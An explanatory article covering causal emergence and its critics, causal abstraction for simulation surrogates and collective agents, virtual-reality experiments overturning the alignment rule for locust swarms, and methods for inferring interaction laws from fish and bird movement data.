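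Merging states 1 to 3 into a single state, M, gives a system that always stays in the state it starts in, either M or 4. Averaged over the two starting states, each outcome occurs half the time. The outcome from either starting state diverges from this average by 1 bit, so effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the description with less detail is the better one. Hoel compares the gain to an error-correcting code, which makes a noisy message reliable by treating many different signals as the same symbol.

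Merging can also raise the score of a deterministic system, such as a cellular automaton, if different states lead to the same next state. Hoel gives the example of a network of six logic gates that scores 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits after grouping.

### The objection about weights

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that the gain comes from changing the experiment halfway through. As Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, points out, setting the four detailed states equally often means setting M three times out of four. The score for the merged description assumes that the experimenter sets M only half the time. With the original weights, the gain disappears:

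| Description | How often each state is set | Divergence from the mean outcome | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1/4 each | 0.415 bits for 1, 2 and 3; 2 bits for 4 | 0.81 bits |
| M and 4 | 1/2 each | 1 bit for M; 1 bit for 4 | 1 bit |
| M and 4 | 3/4 for M, 1/4 for 4 | 0.415 bits for M; 2 bits for 4 | 0.81 bits |

Aaronson calls the whole argument "a normalization issue". Anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the merged one, so the detailed state must be at least as useful for prediction. The gain also depends on how finely someone chooses to describe M. If 999 states mixed at random instead of three, the detailed score would fall to about 0.01 bits while the merged score stayed at 1, even though the merged system would behave exactly as before.

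In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replied that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. He defends equal weights most clearly in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), which argues that if the weights had to match across scales, nobody could measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb without accounting for the number of atoms in each. He is right that someone testing a switch should try both positions and need not count atoms. But this justifies equal weights only for the merged description considered alone. The scores of 0.81 and 1 still come from two different sets of interventions, so the difference between them is not information added by merging. Aaronson has stood by his criticism, and he seems to be right on this point.

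Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also object to the equal weights, which they regard as foreign to the system. Their other main objection is that interventions on merged states can be ambiguous. This doesn't matter in the four-state example, because states 1, 2 and 3 behave alike. But suppose state 1 sometimes led to state 4, while states 2 and 3 never did. The effect of setting M would then depend on which of the three states the experimenter had actually set, and Hoel's method would give an average. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the original theory selects the highest-scoring grouping without penalising this kind of distortion. Later versions require the merged states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

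Hoel has revised the theory in response to some of this. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen other measures of causation and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. The 2025 version therefore replaces effective information with two more basic quantities: how reliably a state leads to one particular outcome, and how far different states lead to different outcomes. Hoel scales each from 0 to 1, adds them and subtracts 1.

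The new score can show emergence where the old one does not. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and moves at random within whichever group it starts in. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so the old score shows no emergence. The new score rises from 0.33 for the eight states to 1 for the two groups.

Hoel says that the gain no longer depends on equal weights, and the four-state example supports this. With matching weights, its score rises from 0.41 for the detailed description to 0.81 for the merged one. However, both scores come from the same 0.81 bits. The new score in effect divides the information by the most that a description of that size could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. A higher score means that the simpler description is more reliable for its size. That is a good reason to use it, but Aaronson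 could accept this and still hold that the detailed description leaves nothing out.

The revised theory also drops the search for a single best level. Hoel merges states a few at a time and records how much each merger adds to the score, so a system can have causal structure at several scales. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, argue that even simple systems have such a hierarchy, built from a small subset of their possible scales. The hierarchy is hard to find in practice because the number of possible groupings quickly becomes too large to search as the number of states grows. Hoel's worked examples have eight states, whereas a row of only 20 cells in an elementary automaton has more than a million.

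### Causal abstraction

A high score does not guarantee that a simple model will give the right answer when someone interferes with the system. Causal abstraction tests this directly. It treats both the detailed model and the simple one as structural causal models, and it needs two translations. One turns each detailed state into a state of the simple model, for instance by counting the infected people in a town. The other turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. There are then two routes to a prediction:

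1. Intervene in the detailed model, run it, and translate the result.
2. Translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model, and run that.

If both routes give the same probabilities for every intervention of interest, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one. Israeli and Goldenfeld's check on their labels has the same form, but it uses starting patterns instead of interventions.

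*But where do the variables of my causal model come from* uses cholesterol as an example. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and many combinations give the same total. If LDL and HDL affect heart disease differently, two interventions that produce the same total can have different results, and no model that contains only the total can match both. Eberhardt and Lee found the same ambiguity in Hoel's merged states.

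In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (2023), Dyer, Bishop and colleagues say they were the first to apply causal abstraction to agent-based models. These models can be slow to run, so researchers often train a surrogate, a faster model that imitates the original. A surrogate that imitates ordinary runs may still incorrectly predict the effects of a new policy.

Their simulator models a small epidemic on a square grid. Each cell is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible person with k infected neighbours out of four becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, where α is the chance of catching the disease from one of them. Infected people recover with a fixed probability, and recovered people lose their immunity with another fixed probability. A lockdown sets α to zero for about five steps.

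The surrogates kept track only of how many people were in each condition. One used the standard differential equations for an epidemic, another passed the output of those equations through a neural network, and the last was a neural network alone. Dyer and colleagues trained each of them twice, once on runs without lockdowns and once on a mixture of runs with and without. A further network learned to translate the simulator's parameters into the surrogate's. The table gives the median error over five repeats, in scaled units:

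| Surrogate | Lockdowns in tests, trained with them | Lockdowns in tests, trained without | No lockdowns in tests, trained with them | No lockdowns in tests, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 8.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| Equations and network | 3.4 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Network | 3.5 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

The surrogates trained without lockdowns did far worse when the tests included them. The network on its own had the second-lowest error on ordinary runs but the highest on runs with lockdowns. In one example, a lockdown sharply reduced infections in the simulator, but a surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that infections would rise for a while and then return to roughly their usual course. A government relying on that surrogate would have rejected a policy that worked in the simulator.

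Training on lockdowns made the surrogates less accurate on ordinary runs. Dyer and colleagues describe this loss as minor, which is fair for the two surrogates that contain a neural network, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled. The equations are the only surrogate of the three that a person can readily understand, but they were also the least accurate after training on lockdowns. They assume that everyone mixes with everyone else, whereas people in the simulator can infect only their neighbours, and no choice of parameters fully makes up for this difference.

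Dyer and colleagues measured the average error over a chosen set of interventions, and they note that a surrogate with a low average error can still be badly wrong about a particular intervention. They also had no reason to expect good predictions for policies outside the set, such as closing half the town. The study compares surrogates with a simulator and uses no data from a real epidemic.

### When a group counts as one agent

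People often talk about a country or a company as if it were a single agent that wants things. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use causal abstraction to work out when this is justified. They count a group as a collective agent if modelling it as one rational agent pursuing a goal correctly predicts what the group does, including after interventions. The members need not share a goal or know that they form a group.

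Their first example is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part has the goal of maximising reward, since the critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's is to choose the action the critic rates highest. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version with one decision, the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises reward.

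Two agents with a shared goal do not necessarily act as one. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and both receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck both choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. If each assumes the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair counts as a collective agent.

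Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers intervened by reducing a for particular citizens, as a tax or campaign might. The simple model replaced each country's citizens with one agent whose satisfaction has the same form, and a neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the country's. The researchers compared the simple model's predictions with a baseline prediction that the intervention would change nothing.

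| How each country votes | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total satisfaction | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first voting system, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, then picks the pollution level with the highest total satisfaction. It serves as a check on the method because the citizens' formulas add up to another formula of the same form, which makes each country exactly equivalent to a single agent. The remaining error must therefore come from the learned translation. The median vote is more informative because the simple model still predicted well, even though no proof of this equivalence was available.

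The failure with a random citizen in charge is harder to interpret. Each vote's result depends on who is chosen, so any model that predicts a single figure will often be far off, whether or not the country behaves like an agent on average. Jørgensen and colleagues present this failure as showing how hard it is to learn a translation for this system.

They offer the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. Under their definition, anything counts as a rational agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally, so they exclude as trivial any agent whose behaviour never changes with its circumstances. The models also describe only agents that have already settled into stable strategies, so they cannot represent a group whose members are still learning from one another.

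## Marching locusts and an accepted rule that failed an experiment

Researchers have to infer an animal's rule from its behaviour, whereas the rule of a cellular automaton is known. Young desert locusts, which cannot yet fly, march in the same direction without a leader, in bands that can stretch for tens of miles. For almost twenty years, many researchers accepted the explanation that each locust turns to match its neighbours' direction. In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (2025), Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues put single locusts into a virtual swarm and found no evidence for this rule.

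### The Vicsek model

The rule came from physics. In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, described particles that follow only one of the three rules Reynolds gave his boids, which is alignment. The particles move at a constant speed in a square, and one that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. At every step, each particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a distance r, including itself, and adds a random error:

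direction: θ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

position: x(t + 1) = x(t) + v(t)Δt

Here θ is the particle's direction, x its position, v its velocity and Δt the length of a step. The angle brackets mean an average over all particles within distance r. The error Δθ is equally likely to take any value between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise. To average directions, the program adds the velocities as vectors and takes the direction of the sum, so headings of 350° and 10° average to 0°, not 180°.

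A group's alignment is the length of the sum of all the particles' velocities, divided by the length that sum would have if every particle moved in the same direction. It equals 1 when all the particles move the same way and is close to 0 when a large group moves at random. If three particles out of four head east and the fourth heads west, it is 0.5.

Order appears when noise is low and density is high. At high density, each particle averages over more neighbours, so their random errors largely cancel. Vicsek and colleagues simulated 300 particles at the same low noise in two squares of different sizes. In the larger square, with sides of 25r, each particle started with about 1.5 others in range on average, and the particles formed separate groups heading in different directions. In the smaller square, with sides of 5r, each started with about 38 others in range on average, and the particles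 came to move in one direction, which no rule specifies.

Vicsek and colleagues reported that order grows smoothly from zero, but physicists have since revised this. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) cites later work that likens the change to a gas becoming a liquid. In both accounts, the model predicts that a disordered crowd will become ordered above some density.

### Locusts in a ring

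In 2006, Buhl and colleagues looked for this transition by filming between 5 and 120 young locusts in a ring-shaped arena for eight hours. *Locust Marching Orders* reports that when only two to seven locusts were moving, they rarely aligned. Groups of 10 to 25 mostly marched the same way around the ring but occasionally reversed together. Groups of 30 or more aligned almost immediately and never reversed. Simulated particles behaved much the same, and the threshold roughly matched the lowest densities of marching bands in the wild.

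Two years later, Bazazi and colleagues found that the marching locusts were also trying to eat one another. Yong (2008), in *March of the locusts*, describes how they cut the nerve that carries feeling from the abdomen. In a group, these locusts moved less than others and were six times as likely to suffer injuries from bites. Alone, they moved normally. Locusts with paint over the part of the eye that sees backward were half as likely to move as those with full vision. Iain Couzin, who worked on both studies, said that cannibalism was "directly responsible for the collective motion", according to Princeton University's *What's bugging locusts?*

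This complicated the case for alignment. A locust that flees the one behind and chases the one in front will walk in the same direction as both, even if it never compares its direction with theirs. The ring recordings fit either rule. The crowded groups were also the ordered ones, so if a locust did align, the recordings could not show whether it did so because it had many neighbours or because its neighbours were already moving the same way.

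More recordings would not have solved the problem, because each locust in a group influences the others while responding to them. Salahshour (2026) adds in *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion* that an animal responding only to its neighbours' positions, with a slight delay, can seem to match their direction when researchers fit an interaction law to its track.

### Removing one sense at a time

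Sayin and colleagues therefore ran experiments, starting in Kenya in February 2020, during a large outbreak. They caught locusts from marching bands, disabled one sense in some of them, marked each locust with paint and released it into an undisturbed part of the band.

| Treatment | Locusts | Direction after release |
|---|---|---|
| Handling only | 110 | With the band |
| Antennae clipped, removing smell | 89 | With the band |
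| Paint over the parts of the eyes that detect polarised light | 54 | With the band |
| Paint over the eyes completely | 114 | Random |

The blinded locusts kept walking, probably because others touched them, but this contact often did not determine their direction, even in dense bands. This is compatible with the cannibalism findings if the threat from behind keeps a locust moving and sight determines which way it goes.

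Sayin and colleagues conclude that vision is necessary and sufficient for coordination. The field experiment supports only the claim that it is necessary, because every sighted locust could still feel its neighbours. Better evidence that vision is sufficient came from the laboratory, where locusts marched with projected images that they could not touch or smell.

### A locust in a virtual swarm

In the laboratory apparatus, a locust walks and turns freely while a machine cancels its movement, so it stays in one place. Projectors surround it with a scene containing animated locusts. The scene has to change as the locust moves, and University of Konstanz's *How VR became a key to unlocking animal behaviour* explains that an ordinary video does not react to the animal watching it.

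The virtual locusts, however, keep to the headings the experimenter has chosen, so the real locust can respond to them but cannot make them turn. Setting their headings is an intervention in Pearl's sense, which is very hard to make with live neighbours.

Sayin and colleagues first tested the effects of density and order separately, varying the density of the virtual band from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and its order from 0 (random directions) to 1 (all in the same direction). In 421 usable trials, the real locusts aligned more closely with more orderly bands, and density had no significant effect. A locust could follow even a sparse band if its members moved in the same direction, and some locusts marched more than 40 metres.

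This result alone is weaker evidence against the Vicsek rule than it may seem, because a Vicsek particle in a perfectly ordered band would also align at any density. One neighbour heading north gives the same average as fifty heading north. Density should matter when neighbours' headings differ somewhat, because averaging over more of them gives a better estimate of the band's direction. The partly ordered bands are therefore the real test of averaging.

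The new result also led the researchers to reanalyse the ring recordings from 2006. After they allowed for statistical effects of group size, alignment no longer depended on density. Couzin told Wright, in *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*, that "things we thought we saw weren't there". Buhl supplied the old data and commented on the new paper. He and Stephen Simpson, a co-author of the ring study, then wrote a commentary for *Science* titled "Virtual reality rewrites rules of the swarm" (Sword, 2025, *New paper in Science changes the way we think about locust swarming*).

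Further trials suggested that the locusts were following one another. When the researchers placed 21 locusts, one at a time, just behind an ordered virtual band, seeing others walk away was enough to make them march. Another 12 locusts each saw a single virtual locust ahead and to one side, and followed it closely. A recording of 2,000 real locusts in an arena showed similar pursuit.

### The optomotor response

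Another explanation was the optomotor response, a reflex that makes many animals turn in the direction the scene around them is moving. A locust in a marching band sees a lot of movement in one direction, so the reflex alone might keep it heading the same way as the others.

Earlier evidence for this came from tethered locusts. *Visual processing and collective motion-related decision-making in desert locusts* (Bleichman, Yadav and Ayali, 2023) showed that moving dots affected how much a locust walked, but the tether prevented it from turning. In *Pausing to swarm*, tethered locusts that saw dots moving the opposite way paused for less time and pushed sideways on the ball beneath them, as if trying to turn round.

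Sayin and colleagues compared locusts reared alone, which avoid others, with locusts reared together, which seek company. All were free to turn. Both kinds turned with a field of moving dots, the solitary ones slightly more strongly. But in an ordered virtual band, only the locusts reared together marched with it. The reflex to turn with moving dots is therefore not enough to make a locust march. It could still play some part if solitary locusts override it when they recognise other locusts.

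A stronger experiment tested both the reflex and the alignment rule. The researchers placed each of 50 locusts midway between two virtual bands, one to its north and one to its south, that were marching in the same direction, say east. All the neighbours' headings and the visual motion were therefore eastward. A Vicsek particle would go east, and so would a locust following its optomotor reflex. Adding attraction to the Vicsek rule would not change the prediction, because the pulls to north and south would cancel. The researchers made each virtual locust vanish after a tenth of a second to stop the real locust from fixing on one individual.

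Most of the real locusts walked north or south, straight toward one of the bands. This rules out alignment as the main influence on a locust in that position, though a strong attraction could be masking a weak tendency to align.

### Competition inside the nervous system

Sayin and colleagues propose that a locust responds to where its neighbours are and ignores which way they face or move. Their model is a ring attractor, a network of neurons arranged in a circle, each standing for one direction:

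1. Each visible neighbour excites the neurons that stand for its direction from the locust.
2. Active neurons excite others that stand for similar directions and inhibit those that stand for very different ones.
3. The activity settles into a single peak.
4. The locust walks in the direction of that peak.

When two neighbours lie in similar directions, the patches of activity they produce merge, and the locust heads between the two neighbours. If the directions are far apart, the patches inhibit each other until only one remains. A locust between two bands has one on its left and one on its right, so it should choose one of them, and most did.

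The model also predicts that a locust behind two others will walk between them when they are close together, but follow one or the other when they are far apart. The researchers tested 11 locusts with a pair of virtual ones walking side by side, and the real locusts tended to behave as predicted. This is good evidence despite the small sample, because the model came from earlier work on how animals choose between objects and made a prediction that the alignment rule did not.

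Locusts that pursue one another can end up marching in the same direction, even if none of them has a rule for aligning with its neighbours. A locust heading for a neighbour that is walking north will soon be walking north too, and so will any locust that follows it.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *Allocentric flocking*, simulated groups of 80 and found that getting a whole group to march this way takes a further assumption about how animals record their neighbours' directions. An animal might record a direction relative to its own body ("to my left") or to something fixed in the world ("toward the hill"). The simulated animals gathered into a stationary clump when they used body-based directions, but marched together when they used world-based ones and attraction was moderate. Stronger attraction made them clump even with world-based directions.

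The effect of a steady peak of activity depends on whether the ring encodes directions relative to the body or to the world. If the peak stands for "slightly left", the animal keeps turning and walks in a circle, but if it stands for "toward the hill", the animal keeps a straight course. Fruit flies and many other animals can encode directions relative to the world. Sayin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet described the circuits locusts use to pursue neighbours, so the ring remains an inference from behaviour.

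### Replies and open questions

Some physicists think the experiment was too demanding a test of the Vicsek model. "Nobody would expect the Vicsek model to describe such situations accurately," Alexandre Solon told Wright, explaining that the model describes only universal properties of moving groups. Suraj Shankar agreed about the model's purpose but welcomed the findings as a way to improve simple models. This is a fair defence of the model as physics, but it does not support the claim that locusts follow the rule. The reanalysis also removes much of the evidence that locust groups show the predicted transition.

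The failure of alignment does not establish the ring attractor either, since several other rules can produce marching. Salahshour and Couzin list models based on escape and pursuit, on collisions, and on attraction and repulsion. Krongauz, Ayali and Kaminka (2024), in *Vision-based collective motion*, obtained ordered movement from simulated locusts that used only the flat image available to one eye. The simple rule "walk toward the nearest locust" would also take an animal out of the gap between two bands, though it would less easily explain the switch from averaging to choosing.

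The ring model's predictions also depend on how it represents targets. *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size* (Strickland and Bernoff, 2026) gives the targets a width, while earlier versions treated them as points. With two targets, the revised model still reproduces the published behaviour. With three, it predicts that an animal whose movement is only slightly random will strongly favour the middle one, whereas the point version predicts a series of choices that divide the targets into smaller groups. An experiment with three virtual locusts could help decide between the two versions.

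Other species may follow other rules. In *Reverse engineering the sensory-motor control for schooling in zebrafish using virtual reality* (2025), Li and colleagues found that zebrafish following a virtual leader used its perceived position, not its speed. But researchers in Toulouse include both attraction and alignment in the model they test in *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish*, which pairs real fish with virtual ones.

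Salahshour suggests a more direct test for alignment, in which the experimenter rotates a virtual neighbour's body without changing its bearing from the real animal. Any response would then be to the neighbour's orientation and not its position. However, the animal might be responding to a change in apparent size, because a long body looks narrower end-on than from the side.

Each virtual-reality trial involved one real locust, so the claim that these responses produce a marching band still depends on simulation. Couzin's group plans laboratory experiments with up to 10,000 locusts and more fieldwork. These could show whether the model predicts how a real band moves, but the researchers will again be studying locusts that influence one another.

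## Fish schools, flocks and equations inferred from recorded movement

A virtual-reality experiment tests one animal at a time, and researchers have to think of a rule before they can test it. Ordinary recordings are far more plentiful. A ten-minute video of 100 fish at 32 frames a second contains almost two million positions, all from animals that were free to influence one another. Researchers use these positions to look for a readable law that describes how each animal's movement depends on its neighbours. This is an inverse problem because they infer the rule from the movement, the reverse of a simulation.

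### From hundreds of variables to one curve

A school of 100 fish in a shallow tank has 400 changing quantities, since each fish has two coordinates of position and two of velocity. In principle, a fish's acceleration could depend on all 400, and no recording is long enough to cover so many combinations. The standard solution is to assume that neighbours act in pairs and that their effects add up:

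acceleration of fish i = Σⱼ φ(rᵢⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The sum runs over all the other fish j. Fish i and j are at positions xᵢ and xⱼ, a distance rᵢⱼ apart. The interaction function φ is positive at distances where fish attract each other and negative where they repel. Some versions divide the sum by the number of fish. A similar sum with velocities in place of positions can represent alignment.

The only unknown is now φ, which depends only on distance. Every pair of fish helps to estimate it, and 100 fish make 4,950 pairs in each frame. The arithmetic is also easy. Suppose three fish lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3 body lengths, and φ has the value a for distances below 1.5 and b for longer ones. The first fish has neighbours 1 and 3 body lengths ahead, so its acceleration is a + 3b. The second has an acceleration of −a + 2b, and the third −5b. If the measured accelerations are 0.5, 2 and −2.5, then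 a = −1 and b = 0.5, so the fish repel each other at close range and attract each other when farther apart. Two of the equations are enough to find a and b, and the third is a check.

### Fitting the curve directly

With real data, the equations never agree exactly, so researchers look for the best compromise:

1. Estimate each animal's acceleration from its recorded positions.
2. Divide the observed distances into short intervals, and represent φ by an unknown height at each boundary, with straight lines in between.
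3. Write each predicted acceleration in terms of these heights.
4. Choose the heights that make the squared differences between predicted and measured accelerations as small as possible.

An animal's movement also depends on things other than its neighbours, and a method that ignores them may wrongly attribute their effects to the neighbours. *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics* (de Silva, Zhong and Greene, August 2026) added a second unknown function for everything that acts on an agent individually, such as self-propulsion, drag or a light it swims toward. It fitted both functions at once, sometimes with the general formula for the individual force given in advance and sometimes without it.

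They used only simulations, so they could compare the results with the true functions. For each system in the table, the program learned from 20 short runs with ten agents each:

| Simulated system | Error in the interaction function | Error in the individual force, formula unknown | Error in the individual force, formula known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators that synchronise | 1.2% | 2.0% | almost zero |
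| Self-propelled particles | 12% | 3.0% | 0.06% |
| Cells swimming toward light | 0.02% | 0.006% | 0.0004% |

The visible errors for the self-propelled particles occurred mainly at very short distances, which the particles rarely reached. A recording contains little information about situations that rarely occur in it. For the same reason, extra frames from a single run hardly helped, but extra runs with new starting positions did help.

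These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. In most tests, de Silva and colleagues gave the program exact velocities and accelerations, whereas a camera records only positions. When they estimated velocities from slightly noisy positions without smoothing them first, the results were highly inaccurate.

### Choosing terms from a list

The curve that comes out of a direct fit is readable as a graph but is not a formula. Sparse regression produces an equation with few terms. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz published a widely used version in 2016:

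1. List candidate terms, such as the animal's own velocity, its neighbours' average velocity, and its displacement from the nearest one.
2. Fit the coefficients of all the terms together.
3. Delete the terms with very small coefficients and refit the rest.
4. Repeat until no more terms drop out.

In a tightly aligned school, a fish's own velocity is almost the same as its neighbours' average velocity. Replacing one with the other in the fitted equation makes the fit only slightly worse, so the term that remains may not be the one the fish uses.

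The right term may also be missing from the list. De Silva and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem by simulating agents whose drag rose with the cube of their speed, then fitting a formula that allowed drag to rise only with the square. The inferred interaction function was roughly right, but the individual force and the agents' predicted paths were badly wrong.

### Replacing parts of a network with formulas

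A neural network needs no list of terms, but its weights are unreadable. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues found a way to get formulas out of a graph network, which has a structure like the pairwise equation:

1. One small network takes the states of two agents and produces a few numbers, called a message.
2. The program adds up the messages an agent receives from its neighbours.
3. A second network takes this total and the agent's own state, and predicts its acceleration.
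4. During training, a penalty discourages messages that use more numbers than they need.
5. After training, the researchers record many inputs and outputs of each small network and search for a short formula that reproduces them.

The last step is symbolic regression, which searches for both the form of an equation and its coefficients. This resembles the evolution of household rules in simulated cities, but the search is much easier because each part of the network has only a few inputs.

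Cranmer and colleagues recovered known force laws from simulated particles. For a simulation of dark matter, their method produced a new formula that worked better than the network on unfamiliar data. They did not study animals, whose behaviour may not follow any short formula.

### Zebrafish and attention

A year earlier, Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019), in *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, had trained a network on real fish. They filmed groups of 60, 80 or 100 juveniles and asked the network whether a given fish would be heading to the right or left one second later. It made its prediction from the fish's 25 nearest neighbours:

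z = Σᵢ ΠᵢWᵢ / Σⱼ Wⱼ

Πᵢ is the evidence from neighbour i that the fish will turn right, with negative values favouring a left turn. Wᵢ is the weight, or attention, given to that neighbour. The weighted average of the Πᵢ values, z, is converted into the probability of a right turn. Two separate networks calculate Π and W, each from a few variables, so the researchers could plot how the outputs change with those variables. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, call this kind of interpretation functional because it relates inputs to outputs without explaining the operations inside the network.

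For turns between 20 and 160 degrees, the network predicted the correct side about 85% of the time. A model given only the fish's own movement was correct 60% of the time. Heras and colleagues also trained the network on recordings after shifting each fish's track by a different amount of time, so that the apparent neighbours could not have influenced one another. The network still reached 70%, probably because the positions of other fish indicate where the walls are. Some of the improvement from 60% to 85% therefore does not come from social behaviour.

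The plots showed that a neighbour's effect depends on its speed as well as its position. Zebrafish tended to align with fast neighbours. They were attracted to slow ones at a distance and repelled by them at close range. Closer and faster neighbours carried more weight. The plots also showed an odd region five to seven body lengths behind the fish, where a neighbour turning right made the fish more likely to turn left. The same region appeared with the time-shifted tracks, so it was probably an effect of the walls.

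Heras and colleagues also tested the network on simulated fish that followed known rules, with separate zones for repulsion, alignment and attraction. The network recovered the zones even after the researchers moved or reshaped them. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is not known whether real fish, like the simulated ones, follow a rule of roughly the form that the network can represent.

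Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues later trained some zebrafish to swim toward a light for food and recorded how untrained fish followed them (*A study of transfer of information in animal collectives*, 2023). The untrained fish again gave more weight to fast neighbours, especially those in front.

### When two neighbours are not twice one

The pairwise equation assumes that a neighbour has the same effect whoever else is nearby. Even the Vicsek model breaks this assumption, because a particle averages over its neighbours, so each of ten neighbours has less influence than a single one would. *Interpretable many-body interaction laws for collective motion from few trajectories* (Gutleb, 2026) introduced a method that can measure how a neighbour's effect depends on the others nearby.

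The method, dACE, adapts a technique from atomic physics. It splits an agent's acceleration into a part that depends on the agent alone, a part from each neighbour, a part from each pair of neighbours, and so on. The pair part vanishes when only one neighbour is present. It can describe, for example, an agent that aligns with two neighbours when they are on opposite sides of it but ignores either one alone. dACE builds each part from smooth polynomials and fits the coefficients by least squares, with a penalty on complicated shapes.

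Gutleb trained dACE on 32 short simulations of 30 agents. For a rule that combined the effects of single neighbours, pairs and triples, dACE recovered each part with an error of at most about 0.2% of the typical acceleration. A version limited to single neighbours failed on every rule that involved pairs or larger groups. All versions did badly on a simplified form of Reynolds's boids, because boids respond abruptly when a neighbour crosses a fixed distance, and smooth polynomials approximate sudden changes poorly.

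Gutleb then analysed recordings of real fish, using eight of the zebrafish videos from Heras and colleagues and ten trials with groups of 10 to 151 golden shiners. In the shiners, the combined effect of pairs opposed the effects of single neighbours more strongly as crowding increased. The total response therefore stopped growing, whereas a sum of separate effects would have kept rising.

### How many neighbours a starling follows

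An animal in a crowd could limit its neighbours' influence in several ways. It might respond to every animal within a fixed distance but average their effects, or it might respond to a fixed number of neighbours however far away they are. Biologists call the first neighbourhood metric and the second topological. If a flock spreads out so that the spacing between birds doubles in all three dimensions, a bird with a metric neighbourhood has about an eighth as many neighbours as before, while a bird that follows its nearest seven still has seven.

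In 2008, Ballerini and colleagues reconstructed the positions of starlings in flocks over Rome. A starling's nearest neighbours tended to be at its sides rather than in front or behind, and this pattern faded after the sixth or seventh neighbour in both dense and sparse flocks. They concluded that starlings use a topological neighbourhood, meaning that each bird responds to a fixed number of neighbours rather than to all those within a fixed distance. This would help a flock stay together as its density changes.

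This evidence is indirect because it comes from how the birds were arranged. Heras and colleagues point out that a rule that weights neighbours by how they are moving can make an animal appear to respond to a fixed number of them. They estimated that a zebrafish in a group of 100 responded to about 17 neighbours on average, and that about five of these mattered most. Both numbers could change within a second.

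### Accurate predictions from a wrong law

Researchers usually judge a learned model by how well it predicts movements it has not seen. Gutleb showed why this is a poor test of an interaction law. In the fish recordings, an animal's own past movement predicted its next acceleration far better than its neighbours did. The table gives the percentage of the variation in acceleration that dACE explained. In some tests, Gutleb skipped three frames between the model's input and the movement it had to predict, so that a tracking error in one frame could not affect both:

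| Species | Frames skipped | Own movement alone | With neighbours added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish | 0 | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Zebrafish | 3 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Golden shiners | 0 | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| Golden shiners | 3 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

Including neighbours added between 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. This small influence can still hold a school together, because it acts in a consistent direction over many steps while much of an animal's own random movement cancels out. But a model could get the interactions completely wrong and lose very little accuracy.

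Gutleb demonstrated this with simulated agents that had a strong random drive of their own. Adding a term for each agent's past movement made the next-step predictions several times more accurate. But when the program fitted this term together with the interactions, the recovered interactions were further from the true ones. An agent's past movement is correlated with its neighbours' movement, so the program attributed part of the interactions' effect to the new term. Fitting the interactions first and the agent's own movement second avoided this problem and kept most of the predictive accuracy.

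Nobody knows the true law for real fish, so Gutleb fitted each model separately to two halves of the data. With 1,000 samples in each half, the two laws from Heras's network differed by more than their own size, while those from dACE agreed much better. This comparison can reveal that at least one of the two laws is wrong, but it can miss an error they share, such as an effect of the walls.

### Several laws for one recording

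Even perfect measurements may fit more than one law. De Silva and colleagues simulated agents that only aligned with each other, then fitted eight candidate laws with different combinations of alignment, attraction and individual forces. Four of the laws reproduced the movements almost exactly. One with both alignment and attraction had a slightly smaller error than the true law, 0.000255 against 0.000259. The program still chose the true law because it picks the simplest one when errors are nearly equal.

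In this case the choice hardly mattered, because the unnecessary forces came out close to zero. But preferring simplicity can also remove a real influence that is weak in the recording. Rival explanations of real animals can differ much more, as pursuit and alignment do for marching locusts.

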